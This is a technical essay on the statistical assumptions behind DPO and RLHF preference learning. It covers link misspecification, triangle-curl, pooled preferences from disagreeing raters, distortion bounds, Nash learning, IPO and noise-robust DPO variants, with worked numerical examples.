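DPO effectively applies a weaker KL penalty to prompts where one response is clearly better. The effect is modest, since moving from a slight preference to a near-unanimous one lowers the effective β by about a quarter. But real networks share parameters across prompts, so they may combine comparisons in ways a tabular policy would not. Separate pairs could then interact as the pairs in the chain do.

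**A change of scale.** If the raters' true link is a steeper or flatter logistic curve, the only effect is the change in β described earlier. Kallus removes this effect by defining the target policy by a limit on its average divergence from the reference policy, instead of a fixed β. Doubling all the rewards then leaves the target policy unchanged, because the β that meets the limit also doubles. A team that tunes β until its policy reaches a chosen divergence is doing the same thing informally.

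Kallus also shows that, under fairly general conditions, the votes are enough to recover the reward differences up to scale, even if the link is unknown. The conditions require comparisons among many triples of responses, with a rich range of reward differences. The differences within each triple must add up, and any curve that stretched large differences more than small ones would break this rule, so the differences can only be multiplied by a common factor. With such data, the distorted proportions come from imposing the logistic curve, not from a lack of evidence.

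*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to uniformly chosen pairs ranks responses by their average win rate, or *Borda count*. It also shows that this ranking matches the true rewards if the noise is independent and identically distributed across responses and the better of any two responses wins more than half the time.

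A short proof from the likelihood equations covers a slightly wider case. Let q_i be the probability of drawing response i, and suppose that both responses in a pair come from independent draws of this kind. The frequency of a pair is then proportional to q_i q_j. Equal comparison of all pairs is the special case in which every q_i is the same. Let F be any strictly increasing link with F(−u) = 1 − F(u). After dividing by q_i, the likelihood equation for response i is

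Σ_{j≠i} q_j σ(s_i − s_j) = Σ_{j≠i} q_j F(r_i − r_j).

Both σ(0) and F(0) equal ½, so we can add q_i/2 to each side by including response i itself in the sums. The equation becomes

G(s_i) = H(r_i), where G(t) = Σ_j q_j σ(t − s_j) and H(t) = Σ_j q_j F(t − r_j).

The sums now run over all responses, so G and H are the same functions for every i. Both are strictly increasing. If r_a > r_b, then H(r_a) > H(r_b), so G(s_a) > G(s_b) and s_a > s_b. The implied rewards therefore have the same order as the true rewards.

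The argument requires the loss to have a minimum, which it does if every response that can appear in a pair has some chance of winning and some chance of losing. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores to cover responses that always win or always lose. The penalty adds an increasing term to G, and the argument still holds.

The proof requires pair frequencies of the form q_i q_j. It fails for the chain because all four responses appear in the data but raters never compare A with D. The proof does apply when a team samples two responses from one model for each prompt, as long as raters judge every pair the team draws. If each pair contains one response from each of two models, and the models never produce the same response, a similar argument shows that DPO preserves the order within each model's responses. The argument does not guarantee the order between responses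 from different models.

**Winners and losers from separate sources.** One way of building a dataset makes the logistic link correct by construction. Pukdee and colleagues consider pairs in which the winner comes from a distribution p₊ and the loser comes independently from another distribution, p₋. A pair in which y wins and y′ loses has probability p₊(y) p₋(y′), and the reverse has probability p₊(y′) p₋(y). The odds of y winning are therefore

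[p₊(y)/p₋(y)] / [p₊(y′)/p₋(y′)].

This is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward of log[p₊(y)/p₋(y)]. So if the two models answer independently, a dataset that always marks the stronger model's response as the winner, as in delta learning, satisfies the logistic link even without a rater.

The reward in such a dataset measures how much more typical a response is of the stronger model, which may differ from how good the response is. If the weaker model is also the reference policy and β = 1, a tabular DPO policy exactly copies the stronger model. The winner and loser are not independent if someone produces the winner by editing the loser. Pukdee and colleagues give this as a case where the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong.

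### Triangle-curl

The discrepancy of 0.42 in the first example measures how far three responses depart from the Bradley-Terry model. Wills and colleagues turn this quantity into a measure for a whole population of prompts and responses. Let f(y₁, y₂) be the log-odds of choosing y₁ over y₂. The *curl* of three responses is the sum of the log-odds around the triangle they form:

curl(y₁, y₂, y₃) = f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁).

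If each f is a difference of scores, every score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the curl is zero. The *triangle-curl* is the average squared curl over random prompts and three independently drawn responses to each. Squaring stops positive and negative values from cancelling.

Wills and colleagues prove that triangle-curl is zero exactly when the choice probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model. The cancellation just described proves one direction. For the other, each response gets the score s(y) = f(y, y₀), where y₀ is any fixed response. If the curl of y, y′ and y₀ is zero, then f(y, y′) = s(y) − s(y′), so these scores reproduce all the choice probabilities.

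Their next theorem connects triangle-curl to the *excess loss*, the part of the DPO loss above what the raters' randomness makes unavoidable. For a model that can represent any scores, the lowest achievable excess loss is at most

triangle-curl / 24.

The number 24 is the product of 3 and 8. The best least-squares fit to the log-odds leaves an average squared error of one third of the triangle-curl. The second derivative of the logistic loss is at most ¼, so an error of e in the log-odds adds at most e²/8 to the loss.

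A lower bound needs an extra assumption, that all the true choice probabilities and all the model's predictions lie between δ and 1 − δ for some positive δ. The lowest achievable excess loss is then at least

δ² × triangle-curl / 6.

The first example shows how far apart these bounds can be. If we draw A, B and C with equal probability, three independent draws all differ with probability 2/9. The triangle-curl is therefore 0.42² × 2/9, or about 0.040. The upper bound is 0.0017. The smallest choice probability is 0.0228, so δ can be nearly that large, and the lower bound is about 0.000003. The actual excess loss is 0.00036, about a fifth of the upper bound and 100 times the lower one.

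The theorems also separate this error from insufficient capacity. For scores that come from a standard type of neural network, Wills and colleagues bound the excess loss by the sum of two terms. One depends on the depth and width of the network and approaches zero as the network grows, provided that the target scores are reasonably smooth. The other is triangle-curl/24, which does not depend on the network at all. With scores and choice probabilities bounded as before, the lower bound applies to networks of every size, so a larger model cannot remove the error. A further theorem adds a term for limited data, which also leaves the triangle-curl term unchanged. (The opposite case, in which the Bradley-Terry model holds but the policy class is too small, is the one that Gopalan and colleagues study.)

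These results assume that both responses in a pair come independently from the same distribution. In the chain, which violates this assumption, DPO's excess loss on the compared pairs is zero even though the triangle-curl over all four responses is not. The theorems also exclude pairs in which one response is always preferred, because a probability of 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds. The lower bound shrinks with the square of δ, so it becomes very weak when some votes are nearly unanimous, which is where the logistic and probit curves differ most.

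Triangle-curl also cannot identify the cause of a departure from the logistic model. Raters with consistent rewards and a probit link produce such a departure, and so do groups whose pooled preferences form a cycle. A better link function would help only in the first case.

### What contextual preference accuracy leaves out

A small excess loss is hard to interpret, so Wills and colleagues relate it to the policy's *contextual preference accuracy*. This is the probability, for a random vote on a pair, that the policy has raised the odds of the chosen response over the other one, relative to the reference policy. Unchanged odds count as half. The highest possible accuracy is below 100% because raters disagree. If 84% of them choose B over A, the highest possible score on that pair is 84%, which a policy gets by raising the odds of B.

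A policy's accuracy falls short of the best possible value by at most √(2 × excess loss). In the first example, the excess loss is 0.00036, so the shortfall is at most 2.7 percentage points. The actual shortfall is zero, because DPO ranks all three responses correctly.

The theorem assumes that both responses come independently from one distribution, which is also the condition under which a wrong link preserves the order. A tabular policy that minimises the DPO loss on unlimited data therefore loses no contextual preference accuracy when only the link is wrong. Any shortfall in accuracy in this setting must have another cause, such as inconsistent preferences, a restricted model or too little data.

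This makes contextual preference accuracy a poor measure of the error a wrong link causes, because it shows whether the odds moved in the right direction but not how far. In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, DPO ranks the three responses correctly whichever pairs raters compare, so all four fitted policies have the highest possible accuracy. But their probabilities for C range from 61% to 89%, when the correct value is 75%.

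Wills and colleagues do not present the measure as a guarantee of better responses. They note that it does not detect either of the training failures described earlier, in which the preferred response remains less probable than the rejected one, or both responses lose probability.

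## Preferences pooled from people who disagree

The examples so far gave each response one reward that all raters shared. Real datasets pool labels from many people, who may want different things, and DPO doesn't take the rater's identity as an input. Pooling breaks the logistic assumption even if each person's choices fit it exactly. How much harm this does depends on how the people differ.

### Averages of logistic curves

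Suppose all raters agree that C is better than B and B is better than A, but half of them are careless. For the careless raters, the rewards of A, B and C are 0, 0.5 and 1. For the careful ones, they are 0, 3 and 6. Careless raters choose B over A 62% of the time and careful raters 95%, so the pooled share choosing B is 79%, with log-odds of 1.31. The share for C over B is the same. If the pooled votes followed the logistic link, the log-odds of C over A would be the sum of these two log-odds, 2.62, but they are 1.85.

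On a common scale with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the pooled votes follow the curve

F(u) = ½ σ(0.5u) + ½ σ(3u).

The log-odds of this curve rise by 1.75 per unit of u near zero, but by only about 0.5 per unit when u is large, because almost all the remaining votes for the worse response come from careless raters. On a logistic curve, the log-odds rise at a constant rate. F is still an increasing link, though, so this is an ordinary case of a wrong link that a better one would fix.

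Differences in taste are harder to deal with. Suppose 75% of people prefer A to B by 1 and 25% prefer B to A by 5. The share of comparisons that A wins is

0.75 × 0.731 + 0.25 × 0.007 = 0.55.

DPO therefore gives A a margin of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. But B's average reward is higher by 0.25 × 5 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.5. If the reference policy produces the two equally often and β = 0.1, DPO's policy answers A 88% of the time, while the best policy for the average reward answers B more than 99% of the time.

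The logistic curve flattens, so strengthening an already strong preference adds little to the pooled vote. People in the minority already choose B 99.3% of the time. If their reward difference in favour of B were 50 instead of 5, B's share of the pooled vote would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. With the original reward differences, DPO and the average reward favour different responses whenever the minority makes up between 17% and 32% of the population.

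*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) identifies where DPO's derivation fails. The log-ratios of the policy that is best for the average reward still give the average reward differences, but these no longer determine the probability of a label. That probability is the average of σ over people's individual reward differences, not σ of the average difference. In the example, σ(−0.5) predicts that A wins 38% of comparisons, but it wins 55%.

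A different loss could not recover the average reward from this vote share. If everyone preferred A by a reward margin of 0.20, A would also win 55% of comparisons, but it would then have the higher average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar pair of populations to prove that no deterministic method can always rank responses by average reward from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

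### Hidden context and Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed and random lapses of judgment. They imagine a chatbot for college applicants, trained on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less often, which is slightly more convenient for most customers but seriously harms the students who need the money.

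A Bradley-Terry fit to uniformly chosen pairs ranks responses by Borda count, or average win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if each person always picks the response with the higher reward, a response's Borda count is its percentile in each person's own ranking, averaged over people. A person's reward for a response therefore affects its Borda count only through the number of other responses it beats.

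Their proof that this can differ from the average reward uses three responses.

| Share of raters | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average reward** | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| **Average win rate against the other two** | 60% | 65% | 25% |

A has more than twice the average reward of B, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. The Bradley-Terry fit still ranks B first, because B beats C 90% of the time. A would come first if C were removed from the data, and adding several near-copies of C would increase B's lead. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, calls this sensitivity to near-copies especially natural for language models, which can express the same answer in many slightly different strings.

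Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% who like A best claim to prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls to 35% and C's rises to 55%, so A wins with 60%.

### Two objectives in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested these ideas on Anthropic's dialogue data, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The prompts in the two parts were so different that a model could infer which objective applied, so the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs according to the opposite objective. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B as a reward model on different sets of labels and tested it on 187 pairs of responses to *jailbreak* prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One response in each pair was safe and the other harmful.

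| Labels and type of reward model | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distributional, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distributional, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use *distributional preference learning*, which the team proposed as a partial remedy. For each response, the reward model outputs a probability for each of ten possible scores instead of a single score. A wide spread suggests that hidden context affects how people judge the response. The cautious score is a value near the bottom of the spread, so it penalises responses that do well under one objective and badly under the other.

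The benefit came from the caution, since the distributional model's average scores did worse than the standard model's. The experiment measured how reward models rank responses, not what a chatbot trained on them would write, and the team deliberately made the conflict hard to detect. Still, the experiment shows that pooling two reasonable sets of labels can produce a reward model that often prefers harmful answers.

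### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the result can be. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses x over y with probability σ(κ × utility difference). The number κ is the same for everyone and sets how consistently people choose. (The paper calls it β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

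The *distortion* of a method is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the method's policy. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half the best possible average utility. The earlier example with A and B fits this model with κ = 5. A has a utility of 0.2 for the majority and B has a utility of 1 for the minority, so their average utilities are 0.15 and 0.25. The best achievable average utility is therefore 1.67 times that of a method that always answers A.

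The analysis covers one prompt at a time, with a tabular policy and unlimited comparisons. In place of the KL penalty, it sets a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy and compares each method with the best policy within that limit. The bounds depend on the quantity

D = (κ/2) × (1 + e^−κ) / (1 − e^−κ).

D is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and κ. It measures how much more a slight preference counts, per unit of utility, than the strongest possible one.

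| Method | Conditions | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | No KL limit, one comparison per person, many responses | At least D |
| RLHF and DPO | No KL limit, both responses in a pair drawn independently from one distribution | Between D and D²; at least about κ when κ is large |
| RLHF and DPO | KL limit, independent draws as above | Can grow exponentially with κ |
| RLHF and DPO | KL limit, correlated draws | Can be arbitrarily large |
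| Nash learning | Any KL limit and reference policy, every pair compared sometimes | At most D |

If people choose their favourite response over their least favourite 99% of the time, κ is 4.6, D is 2.34 and D² is 5.5. At 99.9%, D is 3.46 and D² is 12.

The first row of the table uses κ = 4.6 and a population in which 18.7% of people give response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The rest give A a utility of 0 and every other response 0.1. Every pair of responses then splits the vote evenly, although A has an average utility of 0.187 and each of the others only 0.081. With one comparison per person, no method can do better than guess which response is A. If people make several comparisons each, the bound still applies to DPO, Nash learning and any other method that rarely chooses a response that loses to all the others.

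Exponential distortion requires a mismatch between the training data and the reference policy. Again with κ = 4.6, suppose the utilities are as follows.

| Share of people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average utility** | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

In direct comparisons, people choose A over B 70% of the time. But if C appears in the data 100 times as often as A or B, almost every comparison involving A or B is against C. B beats C 5.9% of the time and A beats C 5.1% of the time, so DPO gives B a higher implied reward than A. This matters if the reference policy almost never produces C and the KL limit keeps C rare, because the policy then can't simply answer C. Training instead moves it towards B, whose average utility is about a quarter of A's.

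The bounds for RLHF and DPO are worrying, but they describe worst cases and are not estimates for a real dataset. Gölz and colleagues also leave open whether exponential distortion can occur when the pairs come from the reference policy itself, because the only lower bound they know for RLHF in that case is the one without a KL limit.

### Majorities that form a cycle

In 1785, Condorcet described how a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when each voter has a consistent ranking. The same can happen when every rater follows the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose three groups of equal size give the following rewards.

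| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Groups 1 and 3 choose A over B 95.3% of the time and group 2 does so 0.2% of the time, which gives a pooled share of 63.6%. By symmetry, the pooled shares choosing B over C and C over A are also 63.6%.

As with the three flats earlier, no scores can reproduce these majorities, so changing the link cannot help. Triangle-curl does not distinguish such cycles from a wrong link, but *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) counts cycles directly. It gives less weight to cycles in which one vote is nearly even, since that vote is ambiguous.

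If raters compare all three pairs equally often, each response wins half its comparisons, so DPO gives all three the same implied reward and leaves the reference policy unchanged. The average rewards are also equal, at 3 each, so DPO's result is correct by that standard. But the loss is 0.037 above the unavoidable level, compared with 0.0005 in the first probit example, which is a sign that the model fits these preferences poorly.

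The result is much worse if one pair is missing. With only A–B and B–C in the data, DPO fits both vote shares exactly and predicts that people choose A over C 75% of the time, but they actually choose C 64% of the time. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the policy answers A more than 99% of the time. It would answer B if A–B were missing instead, and C if B–C were missing.

### Nash learning from human feedback

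Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid cycles by not giving responses scores at all. They train a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a random person prefers the first. They then look for the policy π that maximises

min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′),

where P is the probability that a response from π beats a response from a rival policy π′. This defines a game between two policies in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Any policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every rival.

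In the three-group example, a policy that always answers A loses 64% of the time to one that always answers C. The equilibrium policy gives each response a probability of one third, and no other policy beats it. A KL penalty on both players guarantees that the equilibrium is unique, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains.

The distortion bound follows from the same property. Let U(π) be the average utility of a policy and let ℓ be the average slope of the logistic curve between 0 and κ, which is (σ(κ) − ½)/κ. For every person,

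P(x preferred to y) − ½ ≤ κ [¼ u(x) − ℓ u(y)],

because ¼ is the steepest slope of the curve and utilities are never negative. Now average over people, with x from the Nash policy and y from the policy with the highest average utility within the KL limit. The left side is at least zero, since the Nash policy wins at least half the time. Therefore ¼ U(Nash) ≥ ℓ U(best), and the ratio of the two utilities is at most 1/(4ℓ), which is D.

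Munos and colleagues also argue that Nash learning reflects diverse preferences better. In their example, the pooled preferences of three types of people form a cycle. If one type is slightly rarer than the others, the policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward always gives the same answer, and it switches to a different answer if that type becomes slightly more common. The Nash policy keeps the probability of each answer close to one third. This contrast depends on ignoring the KL penalty. If the types make up 32.3%, 33.8% and 33.8% of the population, the implied rewards differ by at most about 0.02. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, DPO gives the three answers probabilities of about 37%, 33% and 30%.

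Nash learning brings back most of the components that DPO removed. It needs a separate preference model, and training has to generate two responses to each prompt, one from the current policy and one from a second policy. In one version the second policy is a mixture of the current and initial policies, and in another it is based on a running average of past parameters. The preference model's prediction then serves as the reward for a reinforcement learning step. Munos and colleagues tested the method on only one summarisation task and used another language model as the judge, so there is limited evidence that the added complexity is worthwhile.

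The method also responds only to how often people choose a response, not to how much they care. Like DPO, it would choose A in the earlier example with κ = 5, where A wins 55% of comparisons. The loss of a factor of 1.67 is within its guarantee of 2.53. In the three-response example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, it does better than DPO because A beats both other responses and has the highest average reward.

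### Average utility as the standard

Distortion measures methods against average utility, a standard that is itself open to dispute. Average utility is attractive mainly because it gives more weight to the student who needs a grant than to the one who finds the information slightly tedious. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it has well-understood properties in decision theory, and that least-squares regression would recover it if people could rate responses on a common scale. Gölz and colleagues treat a high average as necessary but not sufficient for a model that serves a diverse population.

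One person's utility is hard to compare with another's. In the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 5 means only that a person chooses one reply over the other at odds of 148 to 1. Someone might choose the version of a reply without a typo at those odds and still hardly care about the typo. Averaging rewards across people therefore gives more weight to those who choose consistently, even if they have no more at stake. Gölz and colleagues put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 with the same κ, which is an assumption about people that the labels can't confirm.

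Even with a reliable common scale, averaging could let a small group with extreme preferences decide the outcome, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous. A vote limits that group's influence but ignores real differences in need. Average utility is therefore more convincing as a check for serious failures, such as the chatbot that stops mentioning grants, than as the single number a policy should maximise.

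A policy can also do well on average but badly for one group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies distortion at the level of groups. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, argue that a single reward estimate will be either poor for every group or unfair to some, so they train a set of policies instead. Their algorithm goes through the labels in random order. At each one, it discards the candidate policies that rank the pair wrongly, unless all of them do. Different orders favour different groups' labels, so repeating the process with small random changes to the surviving policies produces a varied set. A developer could then use a few examples of a new user's preferences to match that user to one of these policies.

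Recording which person gave each label would help with any of these standards. Two labels from the same person show which preferences go together, and pooling the labels anonymously loses this information. In the population where every pair splits evenly, a method that used these records might still be able to identify A.

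## Labels that are certain or mistaken

The logistic curve never reaches 0 or 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model even a far worse response sometimes wins, and the less often it wins, the worse it is. In real data, some responses win every comparison, which the curve can match only with an infinite reward difference. Some labels are also mistakes, such as misclicks, and these give bad responses more wins than the model predicts.

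### Responses that always win

Suppose every rater prefers A to B. The log-odds of the vote are infinite, and the DPO loss on the pair, −log σ(m), keeps falling as the margin m grows. The margin is β times the difference between the log-ratios for A and B, so whatever the value of β, an infinite margin requires an infinite difference, and B's probability goes to zero. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, describe this as a KL penalty that weakens as preferences become more certain. The table shows the effect when the reference policy gives A and B equal probability.

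| Share preferring A | DPO's margin | Probability of B, β = 1 | Probability of B, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 10% | 45% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1% | 39% |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 0.01% | 28% |
| 100% | No limit | 0 | 0 |

When the vote is nearly unanimous, tiny differences in it have large effects on the margin. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds as much as going from 50% to 91%.

Labels in preference datasets are often unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one response to another, three randomly chosen voters all agree 52% of the time, and five all agree 33% of the time. A dataset with a single label per pair looks unanimous on every pair. If each prompt has only one pair, a tabular policy trained indefinitely on that dataset would stop producing the losing response altogether. With an 80% preference, one label in five favours the response that most people like less, and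 the policy would then drop the one most people prefer.

When pairs share responses, a few wins can keep the margins finite, provided no group of responses wins every comparison with the rest. Suppose A and B each beat the other sometimes, but neither ever loses to C. Adding the same amount to the implied rewards of A and B leaves the loss on the A–B pairs unchanged and lowers it on every pair that includes C, so training keeps pushing C's probability towards zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect this to be common with language models, because a response that appears in the data only once loses its only comparison half the time, on average.

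The weight on a pair shrinks roughly like e^−m as its margin m grows, so under plain gradient descent a tabular policy needs about e times as many steps for each further unit of margin. Early stopping therefore provides some of the regularisation that β is supposed to provide.

### Whether a separate reward model helps

Two-stage RLHF fits its reward model with the same logistic loss as DPO, so the best reward difference for a unanimous pair is also infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues still expect the two methods to behave differently in practice, because engineers regularise reward models and rarely fit them completely, which keeps reward differences finite. If the fitted difference is 3, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of the preferred response by about 20 at β = 1 and by about 1.35 at β = 10, so β still controls how far the policy moves from the reference.

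This is a claim about training habits. A DPO run that stopped at a margin of 3 would give the same odds, but DPO has no separate stage in which to limit the margin. A reward model also learns from the same labels. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, which trains the policy to match an explicit reward model, acknowledges that this approach still requires extracting a reliable reward from noisy preferences. It suggests maximising the worst-case improvement over a range of plausible reward models.

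### The ΨPO objective

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues traced the problem to the log-odds, which have no upper limit, and wrote down an objective in which another function can take their place. They call it Ψ-preference optimisation, or ΨPO. With β for their τ, it is to maximise

E[Ψ(P(y preferred to y′))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y comes from the policy π, y′ comes from a fixed distribution μ, usually the one that produced the responses in the dataset, and Ψ is any function of the win probability that never decreases. Averaging over y′ gives each response a fixed score,

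g(y) = E[Ψ(P(y preferred to y′))], with y′ drawn from μ.

The objective is now the RLHF objective with g as the reward. The DPO derivation therefore applies unchanged, and the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/β).

If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, Ψ(P(y preferred to y′)) equals r(y) − r(y′). The score g(y) is then r(y) minus a constant, so ΨPO has the same best policy as RLHF and DPO. If the Bradley-Terry model doesn't hold, the best policies no longer match, because ΨPO averages the log-odds while DPO fits the votes by maximum likelihood.

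ΨPO is a family of objectives in which Ψ transforms win probabilities, but it is easily mistaken for a family of loss functions. The generalised family of Tang and colleagues, by contrast, varies the loss curve that training applies to the margin. Descriptions of IPO, the best-known new member of ΨPO, can also mislead. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) presents IPO as DPO with an extra regularisation term. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the correct formula but calls it a squared hinge loss. IPO's loss rises again once a pair has passed its target, whereas a hinge loss stays at zero.

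### How IPO gets a finite target

IPO takes Ψ to be the identity, so that g(y) is simply the average win rate of y against μ, or its Borda count. Write h(y,y′) for the log-ratio of y minus that of y′, where each log-ratio compares π with π_ref. The best policy satisfies

h(y,y′) = [g(y) − g(y′)]/β,

and since win rates lie between 0 and 1, the gap can never exceed 1/β.

One could train a policy by minimising the squared difference between the two sides of this equation, but estimating g takes many votes. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that a single label I will do, where I is 1 if y won and 0 if it lost. Minimising

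E[(h(y,y′) − I/β)²]

leads to the same policy. To see why, write h(y,y′) = a(y) − a(y′), where a is the log-ratio of a single response, and expand both squares. They share the term h², and the terms without π don't affect the minimum, so only the cross terms could differ. These are −2/β times E[h I] and −2/β times E[h(g(y) − g(y′))]. Both expectations equal E[a(y)(2g(y) − 1)] if y and y′ are independent draws from μ, because the average win rate of μ against itself is ½.

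Each label also gives the result of the pair in reverse order, with I = 0. If h is the gap between winner and loser, averaging the squares for the two orders gives

½(h − 1/β)² + ½h² = (h − 1/(2β))² + a constant.

The target for the log-ratio gap is therefore 1/(2β), so the target margin is ½ whatever the value of β. If a share p of the votes on a pair goes to y₁, the average loss is lowest at a margin of p − ½.

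| Vote share | DPO's margin | IPO's margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | No limit | 0.50 |

The same β has different effects in DPO and IPO. Near an even vote, DPO's margin changes four times as fast with the vote share as IPO's does, so comparing the two methods at a single β is not very informative.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrated the difference with small *bandit* problems, in which a policy chooses among a few actions without a prompt. In the simplest problem, everyone prefers action A to action B, and the reference policy gives them equal probability. A policy trained with DPO ends up choosing A every time. A policy trained with IPO chooses A 99.3% of the time at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10.

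Another problem has three actions, A, B and C, and one label for each pair. A beats B and C, and B beats C. The team trained both methods for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds. DPO always converged on A, whatever β was. The higher β was, the closer IPO stayed to the reference policy. At β = 1, IPO's formula gives A, B and C probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%.

In another example, action C never wins, so DPO should eliminate it and IPO should only make it less likely. The argument is sound, but the dataset printed in the paper contains only A over B and B over A, so neither loss would change C's score. This is probably a misprint. With one added label for A over C, DPO eliminates C as described, and IPO at β = 1 gives it a probability of 23%.

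The last example has four actions and includes a cycle. The paper reports that at β = 0.1 IPO chose the action that beats each of the others 75% of the time, while DPO chose one whose main advantage is a 99% win rate against a single other action. This DPO result is hard to explain if all pairs were equally common, because DPO would then rank actions by average win rate, which is 69% for IPO's choice and 50% for DPO's. DPO's reported choice probably reflects uneven sampling or some other detail of training.

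### Mistaken labels

Suppose raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, but an error reverses each label with probability ε. A label favours y₁ if the rater chose y₁ and no error occurred, or if the rater chose y₂ and an error did. With u as the reward difference,

P(label favours y₁) = (1 − ε)σ(u) + ε[1 − σ(u)] = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(u).

This link never reaches 0 or 1, however large u is in either direction. At ε = 0.05 it ranges from 5% to 95%, so even with unlimited votes DPO's margin cannot exceed log 19, or about 2.94. Labelling errors therefore make DPO understate large reward differences relative to small ones, as heavy-tailed noise does.

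With a single label per pair, the ceiling disappears, because a wrong label looks just as certain as a right one. Houliston and colleagues point out that DPO may even learn most strongly from wrong labels, because a policy that has learned sensible preferences from other pairs will have a low margin on a mislabelled pair, which gives that pair a large weight in the gradient. They propose weakening the updates on pairs whose rewards are uncertain.

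Cao and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of pairs in modern preference datasets may be corrupt or inconsistent, but it is hard to tell how many labels are wrong because honest disagreement can look exactly like error. For example, the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers would result if they all had identical, certain preferences and errors reversed 16% of the labels. It would also result if there were no errors and each labeller independently chose the better response 84% of the time.

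### Conservative and robust DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, examine two corrections that use an assumed error rate. *Conservative DPO* (cDPO), which they credit to Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, treats each label as right with probability 1 − ε:

L_cDPO = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

If all the labels on a pair agree, this loss is lowest when σ(m) = 1 − ε. At ε = 0.05 the margin settles at a finite value, 2.94, so β again affects the trained policy.

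cDPO restrains the policy but does not undo the errors. In effect, it adds a further round of errors to votes that already contain them. If the true reward difference is 2, raters choose the better response 88.1% of the time and 84.3% of the recorded labels favour it. DPO infers a margin of 1.68 from these labels, and cDPO goes down to 1.44.

*Robust DPO*, which Chowdhury and colleagues introduced, subtracts the loss for the reversed label where cDPO adds it:

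L_robust = [−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

The robust DPO loss, averaged over possible label errors, equals the ordinary DPO loss on the correct label. This is because the terms for the reversed label cancel, and the coefficient on the correct one is [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1. With unlimited votes, robust DPO therefore recovers the true reward difference.

| Labels on the pair, with ε = 0.05 | DPO | cDPO | Robust DPO |
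|---|---|---|---|
| One label, or several that all agree | No limit | 2.94 | No limit |
| Unlimited labels, true difference 1 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Unlimited labels, true difference 2 | 1.68 | 1.44 | 2 |
| Unlimited labels, true difference 5 | 2.82 | 2.19 | 5 |

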